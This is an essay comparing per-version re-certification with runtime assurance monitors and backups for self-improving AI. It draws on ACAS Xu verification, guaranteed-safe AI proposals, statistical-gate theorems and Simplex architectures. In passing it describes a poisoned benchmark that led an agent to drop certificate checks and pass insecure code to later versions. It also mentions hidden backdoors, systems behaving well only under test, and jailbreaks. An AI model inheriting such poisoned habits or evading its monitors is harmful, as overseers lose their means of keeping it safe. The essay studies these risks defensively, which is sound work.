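# Whether re-certifying every version can replace runtime assurance in rapidly self-improving AI

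## What changes when an AI system improves itself, and two ways to keep it safe

A self-improving AI system makes lasting changes to the weights of its neural networks or to the code, prompts and tools around them. Each change creates a new version, which is the fixed state of the whole system until the next update. A guarantee that engineers established for an earlier version does not automatically cover the current one. One remedy is re-certification, which means establishing again that each new version meets its requirements before it runs. Another is runtime assurance, a design from control engineering in which the changing part runs unverified while a small trusted monitor watches it and switches control to a trusted backup when safety is at risk. Few authors have compared the two and asked whether re-certification makes runtime assurance unnecessary.

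### Updates and the loop that produces them

Updates differ in how much of the system they change. Retraining gives a network a new set of weights. Fine-tuning continues training an existing network on a limited set of new examples, and usually changes the weights less. A new architecture changes the number, size or kind of layers, so the old and new weights no longer match up one to one. Many current systems leave the weights alone and instead rewrite the agent code, which is the program that prompts a language model, runs its tools and acts on its output. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) counts an instruction as an update if the system keeps it for later tasks, but not if it is only a reminder for the current task.

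The loop is much the same whatever the update changes. The system proposes a change, checks it, accepts or rejects it, and starts again from the result. Pu and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that keeps submitting patches without testing them. The agent diagnoses the habit, drafts a standing instruction to run tests first, tries the instruction on held-out coding tasks, and keeps it if the results are good enough. The gate is the procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed update before it runs, and re-certification has to happen there.

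*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example, a system built around a language model with frozen weights. It starts as a simple program with one part that solves tasks and another, the meta agent, that edits the whole program, including itself. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier variants, favoring those that scored well and have few offspring. The parent writes a modified copy of itself, and the system tests the copy on benchmark tasks and adds it to the archive with its score. In the main experiments, the researchers kept the evaluation outside the agent's control. This precaution matters because, as Pu and colleagues warn, a system that can rewrite its own improvement procedure may invalidate earlier verification results.

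Rewriting code alone can greatly change a system's behaviour. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a similar loop in *Mendel Gödel Machine* to raise one model's score on the Polyglot coding benchmark from 50.8% to 93.3% without changing its weights, so a verifier that inspected only the network would have found nothing to re-check.

These systems descend from the Gödel Machine, which had a much stricter test for changes. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed it in 2003 as a system that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Its recent successors rely on observed performance instead of proof, according to *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026). The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues built on, evaluates variants in stages of 10, 50 and 200 tasks, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026).

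A gate of this kind measures whether a version has become better at the tasks, but it doesn't establish that the version never does a particular harmful thing. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Roesner and Kohno poisoned a hyperagent's benchmark with tasks that used self-signed certificates, which no outside authority vouches for. The meta agent added a standing instruction to skip checking whether a website's security certificate is genuine. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

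### A collision-avoidance network

A much smaller system makes the choice between the two remedies easier to see. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that tells an unmanned aircraft whether to hold its course or turn when another aircraft comes near. The original design looks up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is too large for older avionics (*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, 2020). Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to approximate the table in about 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested a new verification method on an early prototype of these networks, and the networks have remained a standard test case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists all 45 among its benchmarks.

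Each network has six hidden layers of 50 nodes and about 13,000 weights. A node adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network takes in five numbers: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It outputs five scores, one for each advisory: "clear of conflict", a weak turn to the left or right, and a strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. A separate network covers each combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values), which makes 45 networks in total.

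Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, and one of them will serve as the running example:

> If an intruder is close, straight ahead and flying toward the aircraft, the network never outputs "clear of conflict".

In the formal version, the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of dead ahead, and its heading is within about 2.4 degrees of exactly opposite to the aircraft's. The aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. For every combination of inputs in these ranges, the score for "clear of conflict" must not be the lowest of the five. Katz and colleagues proved this for all 42 networks they tested it on.

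One of those 42 networks failed a different test. It handles cases where the previous advisory was "weak left" and the vertical separation is large, and in a certain region it should either repeat "weak left" or output "clear of conflict". The verifier found an input for which it did neither. Katz and colleagues announced that they would fix this by retraining the network. Retraining produces a new version with new weights, and that version might output "clear of conflict" in front of an oncoming aircraft even though the old one never did. Here people decide to retrain the network and do it once, but with a self-improving controller the same doubt would arise after every round of its loop.

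### What a proof about one version covers

The property above is a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three related terms that engineers use loosely. Verification determines whether a system meets its requirements, validation determines whether it meets its users' needs, and certification determines whether it conforms to a set of criteria or standards for systems of its class. From here on, verification has the narrower meaning used in work on neural networks, a proof that a version meets a specification for every input the specification covers.

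Testing can reveal a violation, but it runs a version on only a finite number of inputs. Developers had tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the network accepts a continuous range of distances, angles and speeds. Katz and colleagues point out that no finite number of tests can rule out a faulty output between the tested points. Re-certification therefore gives a stronger guarantee when it rests on proofs than when it rests on tests.

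A gate, or the verifier inside it, is sound if it never accepts a version that breaks the specification and complete if it accepts every version that meets the specification. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a gate that rejects everything is sound and a gate that accepts everything is complete.

Katz and colleagues proved their mathematical method both sound and complete, but their program computed with rounded numbers, and they acknowledged that its safeguards against accumulated rounding error did not guarantee soundness. The program was also incomplete in practice, because it ran out of time on four of the 45 networks for one of the ten properties. Many verification algorithms still assume exact real numbers while the networks run in finite precision, as Ladner and colleagues note, so an answer very close to the boundary of a property can depend on the machine that computes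 it.

Even a flawless proof concerns one set of weights. Write $f_\theta$ for the function that a network with weights $\theta$ computes, $X$ for the inputs that the specification covers and $Y$ for the outputs it allows. Verification then establishes the statement

$$\text{for every } x \in X:\quad f_\theta(x) \in Y.$$

The weights are fixed numbers in this statement. Replacing $\theta$ with $\theta'$ gives a different statement about a different function, and the new statement may be true or false.

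A toy network from the *Reluplex* paper makes this concrete. It has one input, two hidden nodes and one output, and its output always equals its input:

$$f(x) = \max(0, x) - \max(0, -x) = x.$$

Suppose the specification requires the output to be at most 1 for every input between 0 and 1. The proof is immediate because the output equals the input. If an update raises the weight on the first term by one per cent, an input of 1 produces an output of 1.01, which breaks the specification. If the update instead lowers the weight by one per cent, the new version meets the specification, but the old proof doesn't show this because it relies on the output being equal to the input.

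Networks of realistic size behave no better. Another of the ten properties requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. Katz and colleagues checked it on 36 networks, all with the same layers and the same number of weights. One met it and 35 violated it. The 36 were trained for different situations and are not successive versions of one network, and a lightly fine-tuned successor may resemble its predecessor far more closely. Still, the result shows that a network's behaviour cannot be inferred from its shape. The researchers later judged the 35 violations acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory, so the specification had required something unnecessary.

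### The two answers on the example

Under re-certification by proof, the retrained network stays on the ground while a verifier examines its new weights. If the verifier proves the property, the aircraft may load the new version. If the verifier finds a counterexample, meaning an actual encounter in which the network outputs "clear of conflict" with an intruder coming head-on, the network goes back to training. If time runs out without a verdict, a sound gate also has to reject the network, even though it may be good. After a rejection, the aircraft either keeps the old version, with the fault that prompted the retraining, or flies without a network. After an acceptance, no other device monitors the network in flight.

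Under runtime assurance, the retrained network is used in flight without a proof. It is now the advanced component, the capable, changing and unverified part of the design (Hobbs and colleagues write "primary controller"). The monitor checks whether the current encounter falls within the region in the specification. If an intruder is close, ahead and oncoming, and the network outputs "clear of conflict", the monitor discards that output and a simple backup commands a turn instead. The monitor's job is far smaller than the verifier's because it checks only the current encounter, while the verifier has to cover every point of a five-dimensional region.

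The monitor also does not depend on the network's weights. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that engineers need not repeat the safety verification when the advanced component changes, which suits a rapidly changing system. But they caution that runtime assurance is meant to raise confidence in safety, and that designers still need some confidence in the advanced component itself. The backup must also be able to take over while a turn can still help.

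In this small example, both methods guarantee the same rule about one output of one network. Neither shows that the aircraft will not collide. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analysed the prototype's networks together with the motion of the aircraft they steer, and found the compression unsafe.

### The question

Suppose an AI system produces new versions of itself in rapid succession, and a gate re-certifies each one before it runs. Can the operators then remove the monitor and the backup without making the system less safe?

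Replacing runtime assurance means removing the monitor and backup and relying on certification before each release. Hardly anyone would object to adding certification while keeping both. The disputed claim is that certification can be good enough for the system to run without a backup. The strength of that claim depends on what certification requires. A proof guarantees the certified property for every input it covers, while test scores, which today's self-improving agents rely on, give evidence about the inputs tested.

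Four points decide the matter:

1. Proof reuse. The verification record of one version may make the next version faster to verify, or each proof may have to start from nothing.
2. Speed. A verdict is of use only if it arrives before the system has moved on. The 2026 competition allows 116 seconds for each pairing of an ACAS Xu network with a property, and those networks are minute beside a language model.
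3. The range of provable properties. "Never output 'clear of conflict' in front of an oncoming aircraft" translates into inequalities. "Never write insecure code" does not translate so easily, and the safety of a coding agent may depend on it.
4. The need for a fallback. Conditions in operation may depart from those that the specification assumed, or no candidate may pass the gate while the old version has become unfit to run. Something must then control the system, and an operator who has removed the backup needs to have decided what.

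## The case for certifying every version

Developers already repeat the whole safety assessment after retraining a learned component, according to *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023). They also write a new safety case, which is the documented argument that the component is safe to use, because nobody can reliably predict how even a small change in the training data will affect the network. Picardi and colleagues find this too expensive and want developers to redo only the parts that a change affects. Advocates of proof before deployment would rather keep the full assessment, base it on mathematics, and make it cheap enough to repeat. If they succeed, every part of the running system will be trusted, and operators might not need a backup.

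### Proof before deployment

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that anyone who wants to be sure a powerful AI never lies or escapes must write those requirements down and "never run versions that don't provably obey them".

Tegmark and Omohundro's main tool is proof-carrying code, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that running it will meet a specification. Computers would run powerful software only if it had such a proof. The AI may write the code and the proof, but not the program that checks the proof. This works because finding a proof can take an enormous search, while checking one is quick. They mention a checker for the formal language Metamath that has only 300 lines of Python. A self-improving system could therefore write its own successor, and people would need to trust only the specification, the checker and the hardware.

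Under runtime assurance, by contrast, the advanced component stays untrusted for as long as it runs, and the monitor has to contain whatever that component becomes. Tegmark and Omohundro think a sufficiently capable AI will find any gap. They argue that a computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be a way to violate it, and a malicious AI will exploit it.

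This is correct for a fixed machine with a precise specification, because checking every state would itself be a proof. But the shortest proof may be too long for anyone to find, so failing to find one doesn't mean that a violation exists. The argument also applies to the system as a whole, so the proof it requires need not be about the part that changes. For example, engineers may be able to prove that an unverified controller is safe when a monitor and a backup surround it.

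Omohundro takes a similar approach to today's models. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by Nora Ammann, he agrees that verifying the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, is unlikely to be practical. He would instead place a gatekeeper between the model and the world. The model would have to submit each solution with a proof that it meets the specification, and the gatekeeper would check the proof before letting the solution take effect. The 2023 paper also predicts that powerful deployed systems will generally not be neural networks. Networks would discover the algorithms, and other tools would turn those algorithms into ordinary code that can be verified. So neither author promises a proof about each new set of weights in a large network.

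*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out a broader programme with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. Without a world model, a proof can cover only a network's inputs and outputs, so the proof in the collision-avoidance example does not cover what happens to the aircraft.

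The programme accepts guarantees short of certainty. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and consider level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee. The lower levels are tests of increasing thoroughness. At level 8, the verifier still samples the system's behaviour, but it comes with a formula for how much remains uncovered after a given time. Level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and a formal proof that this probability is zero is a special case. Level 10 also requires that people can read and check the proof.

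Their case against relying on tests is partly historical. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. About a quarter of the bridges that American engineers built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. Better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. A developer could also hide a backdoor that testers have no practical way of detecting, and a deceptive system could recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. In a self-improving agent, such faults have time to spread. The poisoned benchmark described earlier, for example, led a coding agent to pass on an insecure habit to its successors.

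Dalrymple and colleagues add an economic argument relevant to rapid updates. Developers have to pay for a thorough set of tests again with every new system, but a specification and a verification method, once developed, could probably serve for later systems at a much lower cost each. This forecast depends on how much of the work carries over from one version to the next.

Verification before release also lets people learn of a fault earlier. The counterexample that Katz and colleagues found gave them a concrete encounter to use in retraining, with no aircraft in the air. Under runtime assurance alone, the first sign of the same fault may be the backup taking over in flight, when only the backup can prevent an accident.

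### Doing without a backup

A backup is a second safety-critical system, and someone has to build it, verify it and keep it ready. In a self-driving car example, Dalrymple and colleagues give the backup a narrower specification and its own world model, and allow for several levels of backup. Switching off the main controller of a moving car is dangerous, so the backup must be able to bring the car to a safe state from whatever situation the main controller has left it in. This becomes harder as the main controller improves, because if the main controller learns to drive on ice, for example, the backup must be able to recover a car on ice.

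Switching to a backup also has drawbacks. The property about oncoming aircraft covers encounters in which the two aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second and are less than a second apart. A monitor that waited until the encounter entered this region would leave the backup almost no time to turn. To give the backup ten seconds, the monitor would have to evaluate encounters at more than 19,000 feet, where the intruder may still turn away and "clear of conflict" may be the right advice. Some interventions would then be unnecessary, and each would change the controller in the middle of an encounter.

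A certified network needs no time for a handover, because it stays in control. It can also use its improvements in full. Suppose a later version learns to recognise intruders that will pass at a safe distance. If a verifier confirms this, the aircraft can hold its course. A monitor designed around an earlier version would keep overriding the new one, wasting the improvement until engineers redesigned the monitor. More ability could go unused with each round of self-improvement.

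However, a proof can bring these savings only if it covers everything the backup was meant to catch. For the aircraft, it has to cover the whole encounter, not only the network's output in the last second.

Dalrymple and colleagues still want operators to monitor a verified system for signs that the world model is wrong, and to have a trustworthy backup ready. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where work on the paper began, saw a contradiction in this. He likes runtime monitoring, but commented under Ammann's post that it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee".

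The contradiction is only apparent, because the verifier shows that the AI is safe if the world behaves as the model describes, and the monitor checks whether it does. Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, gives an example in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The simulation was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players, but nobody had proved a limit on its error. A monitor could detect when the real ball departed from the simulation and switch to a backup controller. The programme therefore calls for proof before deployment, but not for removing runtime assurance.

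### Small risks over many updates

A more mathematical argument for proof starts from the number of updates. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026), Arsenios Scrivens asks what happens when a gate with a small error rate has to judge updates indefinitely. He calls such gates classifiers, meaning statistical gates that accept or reject an update based on measurements such as test scores or features of the new weights.

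Let $\delta_n$ be the probability that the gate accepts the $n$th update if that update is unsafe, and $t_n$ the probability that it accepts the update if it is safe. Scrivens requires two things of a gate:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\delta_n<\infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}t_n=\infty.$$

The condition on $\delta_n$ limits the total risk. A gate that wrongly accepts 1% of unsafe updates has only about a 0.004% chance of stopping 1,000 unsafe updates in a row, so the error rate has to keep falling. If it falls as $0.01/n^2$, it sums to about 0.016 over all updates, and the chance that an unsafe update ever gets through is at most about 1.6%.

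The condition on $t_n$ excludes gates that are safe only because they reject everything. If the sum of the $t_n$ were finite, the gate would accept only finitely many safe updates, and the system would eventually stop improving.

Scrivens proves that a statistical gate can't meet both conditions if its error rate falls like $1/n^p$ with $p>1$. The proof assumes that the measurements of safe and unsafe updates overlap, so that any result a safe update can produce could also come from an unsafe one. Let $p_+(x)$ and $p_-(x)$ be the probability densities of a measurement $x$ for safe and unsafe updates, and let $A_n$ be the set of measurements that the gate accepts. Then

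$$t_n=\int_{A_n}p_+(x)\,dx=\int_{A_n}\frac{p_+(x)}{p_-(x)}\,p_-(x)\,dx.$$

Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the integral of a product, gives for any $\alpha>1$

$$t_n\le\left(\int\left(\frac{p_+(x)}{p_-(x)}\right)^{\alpha}p_-(x)\,dx\right)^{1/\alpha}\left(\int_{A_n}p_-(x)\,dx\right)^{1-1/\alpha}=C\,\delta_n^{\beta},\qquad \beta=1-\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

The constant $C$ depends on how well the measurements distinguish safe updates from unsafe ones, and Scrivens assumes that it is finite. The last integral is $\delta_n$, the probability of accepting an unsafe update. The inequality therefore implies that a gate that pushes $\delta_n$ towards zero also pushes $t_n$ towards zero.

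If $\delta_n$ falls as $1/n^2$, for instance, choosing $\alpha=3$ gives $\beta=2/3$ and $t_n\le C\,n^{-4/3}$. These terms have a finite sum, so the gate accepts only finitely many safe updates. The same result holds when $\delta_n$ falls as $1/n^p$ for any other $p>1$, using any $\alpha$ larger than $p/(p-1)$ for which $C$ is finite.

The theorem's limit doesn't apply to a sound verifier because $\delta_n$ is zero for every update, so the total risk is still zero after a billion of them. The verifier's acceptance rate for safe updates need not fall. The inequality doesn't constrain it because the set of updates it proves safe contains no unsafe ones, which violates the overlap assumption. The limit thus depends on what information a gate has about an update, and it wouldn't apply to a statistical gate with the same information either. Scrivens accepts something close to this when he writes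 that a classifier may succeed if the system can propose updates only from a region verified beforehand.

Scrivens also acknowledges an exception to the theorem. If the error rate falls more slowly, for example as $1/(n\ln^2 n)$, its sum is still finite, but the best statistical gate can meet both conditions. He regards the faster schedules as the ones that matter in practice. But a designer who is free to set the schedule could choose a slow one, so the theorem doesn't rule out statistical gates in general.

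### A million updates

Scrivens has a second result that covers every schedule and applies to a finite number of updates. Suppose the measurements form two bell curves of equal width, one for unsafe and one for safe updates, whose centres lie $\Delta$ standard deviations apart. Over $N$ updates with a total risk budget $B$, meaning that the error rates $\delta_n$ add up to $B$, no statistical gate can exceed

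$$U=N\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(B/N)+\Delta\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. $U$ is the sum of the acceptance rates $t_n$, or the expected number of acceptances if every proposed update were safe.

For a million updates, a risk budget of 1 and a separation of 1, the gate can accept an unsafe update with probability at most one in a million. It must therefore set its threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe update. The average safe update is 3.75 standard deviations below that threshold, so a safe update clears it with probability 0.000087. Over a million updates, this comes to about 87 acceptances, which Scrivens compares with about 500,000 for a verifier.

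The figure of 500,000 rests on Scrivens's assumption that the verifier accepts half of the safe updates. The experiments in Scrivens (2026), *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, show that the acceptance rate depends heavily on the size of the updates. To reach 50% on a controller with 240 parameters, Scrivens had to use random changes with a standard deviation of 0.00033 per parameter. The statistical gates for the same controller had to judge changes 30 times as large. At that size, the verifier accepts fewer than one update in a million, compared with the assumed 500,000.

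The figure of 87, in turn, favors the statistical gate. Scrivens measured separations between 0.059 and 0.091 on three simulated robots. At those separations, the formula gives fewer than two acceptances in a million updates. So neither gate lets the system improve noticeably when the updates are equally large. The verifier's advantage comes from using much smaller changes, and how much they add up to depends on how often it can start again from a new version.

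The comparison also holds the quality of the statistical evidence fixed. According to the formula, a statistical gate matches the verifier's 500,000 once the separation reaches 4.75. If each measurement separated safe from unsafe updates by one standard deviation, and the errors of different measurements were independent, 23 measurements would be enough, or 36 for a billion updates. A gate could therefore keep up by testing each version a little more thoroughly as the number of updates grows. Scrivens's theorem excludes this by assuming a limit on how well the measurements can separate the two groups.

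His own experiments also support this. He compared the verifier with three gates based on methods from safe reinforcement learning. All three accepted unsafe updates when they could run only short simulations of each update, but two accepted none when they could run the full simulation.

This reply is weak because it relies on the tests being independent, and tests of one system tend to miss the same faults. Repeating a benchmark never reveals a fault that it can't detect. Learned gates can also simply perform badly. Scrivens tried 18 of them on the small controller, and none met both conditions. One neural network that he trained in advance accepted 37% of unsafe updates on average. Another, which he retrained every 50 steps, rejected everything after step 42.

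In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replace the proof that the original Gödel Machine required with statistical evidence that a change improves performance. They spread a fixed risk budget over the whole series of changes. They acknowledge that this guarantee is weaker than a proof. It also concerns improvement on a chosen measure, which is not the same as safety.

Finally, the figure of 500,000 accepted updates does not account for the resources needed to verify each one by proof.

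### The ball verifier

Scrivens's own verifier is very cheap for most updates because it only measures how far a new version is from one already known to be safe. Take a controller with parameters $\theta_0$ that steers a robot around obstacles. Its safety margin $m$ is the smallest distance between the robot and any obstacle over a fixed set of journeys. The Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how far the robot's path can shift when the parameters change by one unit. The verifier accepts a new version $\theta$ if

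$$\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert<r,\qquad r=\frac{m}{L}.$$

The path of an accepted version can shift by at most $L\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert$, which is less than $m$, so the robot can't reach an obstacle. The parameter values within distance $r$ of $\theta_0$ form a ball, which is a simple example of a certified region.

For the controller with 240 parameters, Scrivens found a margin of 0.326 and estimated a constant of 44.57, which gives a radius of 0.0073. Checking whether an update lay inside the ball took 0.01 milliseconds, against 410 milliseconds for a full simulation. The guarantee covers only the 100 journeys he used to measure the margin, each with a fixed start and target. A journey between two other points could still end in a collision, so the specification is much narrower than the continuous range of encounters that Katz and colleagues verified.

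A system that stayed inside one ball would soon stop improving, so Scrivens moves the ball. He measures the margin of the current version, estimates a new constant, and computes the radius. The system then tries updates inside the ball and selects the best one, which becomes the new centre only if a fresh check confirms that it is safe and has a positive margin.

The old proof can't replace a check of the new version. Suppose the new version lies at a distance $s$ from the old centre. The old proof guarantees it a margin of at least $m-Ls$, which is enough to certify a ball of radius $r-s$ around it, but that ball lies entirely inside the old one. To certify anything outside the old ball, the verifier needs new information about the new version, so the verification work has to be repeated with every move.

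The results depend on the task. The 240-parameter controller improved by about 10% in ten such rounds, but in the run that Scrivens reports in detail, its margin shrank from 0.357 to 0.050, and so did its ball. On a simulated robot arm without obstacles, the margin grew as performance improved. When he added obstacles, the margin fell from 0.046 to 0.001 in a typical run. In one of five runs, the verifier accepted six unsafe updates in 400 checks. A sound verifier accepts none, so something the radius estimate relied on must have been wrong in that run.

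Scrivens also derived values for $L$ mathematically, so that the guarantee no longer depends on an estimate. He did this for control networks with up to 17,408 parameters, more than the roughly 13,000 weights in one ACAS Xu network. However, the derived values make the ball much smaller. For the largest of these networks, the derived $L$ is more than 700 times the estimated one, so the radius falls from 0.024 to 0.00003.

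### Tests on language models

In the theoretical paper, Scrivens also applied the ball verifier to GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. He fine-tuned it with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them, here with 147,456 parameters. He counted a version as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was less than twice that of the fine-tuned model. A model could pass this test and still give harmful answers.

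Scrivens estimated the Lipschitz constant from 100 random changes and multiplied it by five as a precaution. Dividing the margin of 16.31 by the resulting constant of 0.168 gives a radius of about 97. He used a radius of only 2.53, because he capped it at half the size of the parameter vector. All 50 changes he sampled within this radius were safe, and so were 92 of the 100 he sampled outside it.

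He reports an acceptance rate of 0.352 for safe changes, which is the 50 safe changes inside the ball divided by the 142 in the whole sample. If he had sampled 100 changes inside the ball and 50 outside, the rate would have been much higher with the same verifier, so the rate doesn't show how often the verifier would accept updates from a real training run.

The absence of false acceptances also depends on the estimated constant being large enough. Using constants from his mathematical bound, Scrivens calculates that a ball has room for about 3.5 training steps on GPT-2 and 2.3 on a model with seven billion parameters, after which someone has to verify a new centre.

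Scrivens's companion study includes a longer run on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, of which LoRA trained about 1.26 million. The ball verifier accepted 158 of the 200 training steps directly. The other 42 went to a safety test of ten adversarial prompts. The model passed every time, and each of these steps became the centre of a new ball. Testing only these 42 steps reduced testing time from about 100 minutes to 21.

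However, these centres had only been tested on the ten prompts, with no proof for any of them, so the balls extended a test result to nearby versions. When Scrivens repeated the run with 50 prompts, the ball verifier accepted 151 steps directly, but the model failed 20 of the 49 tests on the remaining steps. The final version also failed.

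## The case for keeping a runtime safety layer

A gate gives no further protection once it has accepted a faulty version. Control engineers faced this problem decades ago, because factories and armed forces also have to replace software that runs dangerous machinery. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) assumed that some upgrades would contain errors and designed the Simplex architecture to keep the system safe anyway. Simplex became the model for much of today's runtime assurance.

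### The upgrade paradox

Sha and colleagues describe a factory whose research department found a way to raise the yield and quality of a product. The change needed only simple new software logic. But the technician who wrote the old program had left, and the last attempt to modify it had halted production, so the line manager persuaded the company not to try again.

Critical systems often protect against computer failure by running copies of one program on several computers and acting on the majority's output. This guards against a broken machine but not against design errors, which all the copies share. It also leads to what Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade one computer out of three, nothing changes, because the two old copies outvote the new one however good it is. If they upgrade two, the new program takes over, and a bug in it can bring the system down.

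The paradox arises because the vote compares outputs. Sha and colleagues ask only that the computers be analytically redundant, meaning they meet the same requirements but may give different outputs. An airliner's oxygen masks are analytically redundant to its pressurised cabin, since either keeps the passengers alive. For a controller, the most important requirements concern the machine it controls. The machine does its work in its operational states and causes damage or injury in its mishap states, with the hazardous states in between. A new controller may behave quite differently from the old one as long as the machine stays out of the mishap states.

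In the three-computer version of Simplex, one computer controls the machine and the other two check the results. If they detect a violation of the requirements, one of them takes over within two sampling periods of the violation becoming detectable. A single upgraded computer can therefore take control and run the machine better, but it is replaced if it performs badly.

The system also brings in upgrades in stages. It first runs a new controller on live data and monitors its outputs without using them, then gives it control once those outputs have settled. Sha and colleagues demonstrated a one-computer version on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a computer keeps correcting it. They invited audiences to rewrite the controller while it was running and insert any bugs they liked. They reported that the changes could improve the control but never degrade it.

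### One proof for every version

To keep a machine out of mishap states, the monitor must act before they become unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time. The monitor must therefore keep the system in recoverable states, from which the backup can keep it safe indefinitely.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define these states precisely. Let $F(s,a)$ be the state one control step after the system takes action $a$ in state $s$. Let $U$ be the set of unsafe states, and $\beta(s)$ the action that the backup chooses in state $s$. The recoverable region $R$ is the largest set of states for which

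$$R\cap U=\varnothing\qquad\text{and}\qquad F(s,\beta(s))\in R\quad\text{for every } s\in R.$$

The first condition means that no recoverable state is unsafe. The second means that the backup always leads from one recoverable state to another.

At each control step, the advanced component proposes an action $\pi_\theta(s)$, where $\theta$ stands for its current weights. The monitor predicts the state that would follow. If that state is recoverable, the system carries out the proposal, and otherwise it carries out the backup's action:

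$$a=\begin{cases}\pi_\theta(s) & \text{if } F(s,\pi_\theta(s))\in R,\\ \beta(s) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Both branches lead to a state in $R$, so a system that starts in $R$ remains in $R$ however many steps it takes, and it never reaches an unsafe state.

This argument assumes nothing about $\theta$, unlike the proofs of Katz and colleagues. Engineers prove once that $R$ meets the two conditions and that the monitor applies the rule correctly, and the result covers every later version, however complex. Hobbs and colleagues describe this as decoupling safety from the controller's other objectives. Operators of a self-improving system could install a new version every minute without waiting for a verifier.

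The Robotarium, a laboratory that Hobbs and colleagues describe, already relies on a runtime safety layer. Anyone may submit a program over the internet to control its small wheeled robots. Checking each program in advance would take the operators far too long, so they run it unverified and let a safety filter alter any command that would cause a collision. Such a filter can handle successive versions of a self-improving system in much the same way as it handles programs from strangers.

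In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA proved a general version of the Simplex guarantee in PVS, a program that checks every step of a proof. They left the advanced component unspecified and applied the result to three examples with unmanned aircraft.

### A braking rover

Phan and colleagues tested their design on a simulated rover that drives towards a target among obstacles. Its backup begins by braking at 1.6 metres per second squared, so from speed $v$ it needs $v^2/3.2$ metres to stop. The rover must stop at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle. The researchers add 0.01 metres because an obstacle may protrude slightly into the gap between two distance sensors. A state is recoverable if the shortest sensor reading $l$, in metres, satisfies

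$$l\ \ge\ 0.2+0.01+\frac{v^2}{3.2}.$$

At the top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the braking distance is 0.2 metres and the limit is 0.41 metres.

Suppose an obstacle is 0.50 metres straight ahead and a new version of the controller proposes to continue at top speed. In one control step of 0.1 seconds, the rover would cover 0.08 metres. The remaining 0.42 metres is above the limit, so the monitor allows the step. Another step would leave 0.34 metres, which is below the limit, so the monitor rejects the next proposal and the backup brakes. The rover stops after 0.20 metres, 0.22 metres from the obstacle.

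The monitor intervenes regardless of why the new version was driving toward the obstacle. The minimum distance shrinks as speed falls, so a version that had slowed to 0.4 metres per second could have approached to within 0.26 metres. After an intervention, the monitor returns control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which prevents the two controllers from alternating every few steps.

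### Backups that nobody has verified

The original Simplex design moves the burden of proof from the advanced component to the backup. Braking in a straight line is easy to analyse, but engineers have no direct method for constructing a provably safe backup when the equations of motion are nonlinear. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need for one. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical equipment.)

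In their design, the advanced component proposes the next command, and an unverified backup planner extends it into a complete plan. The plan must end in behavior that can safely continue forever, such as a car standing at the roadside or several aircraft flying in separate circles. The monitor simulates the plan. If the plan is safe throughout, the monitor stores it and the system carries out the plan's first command. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the system continues with the last plan that passed.

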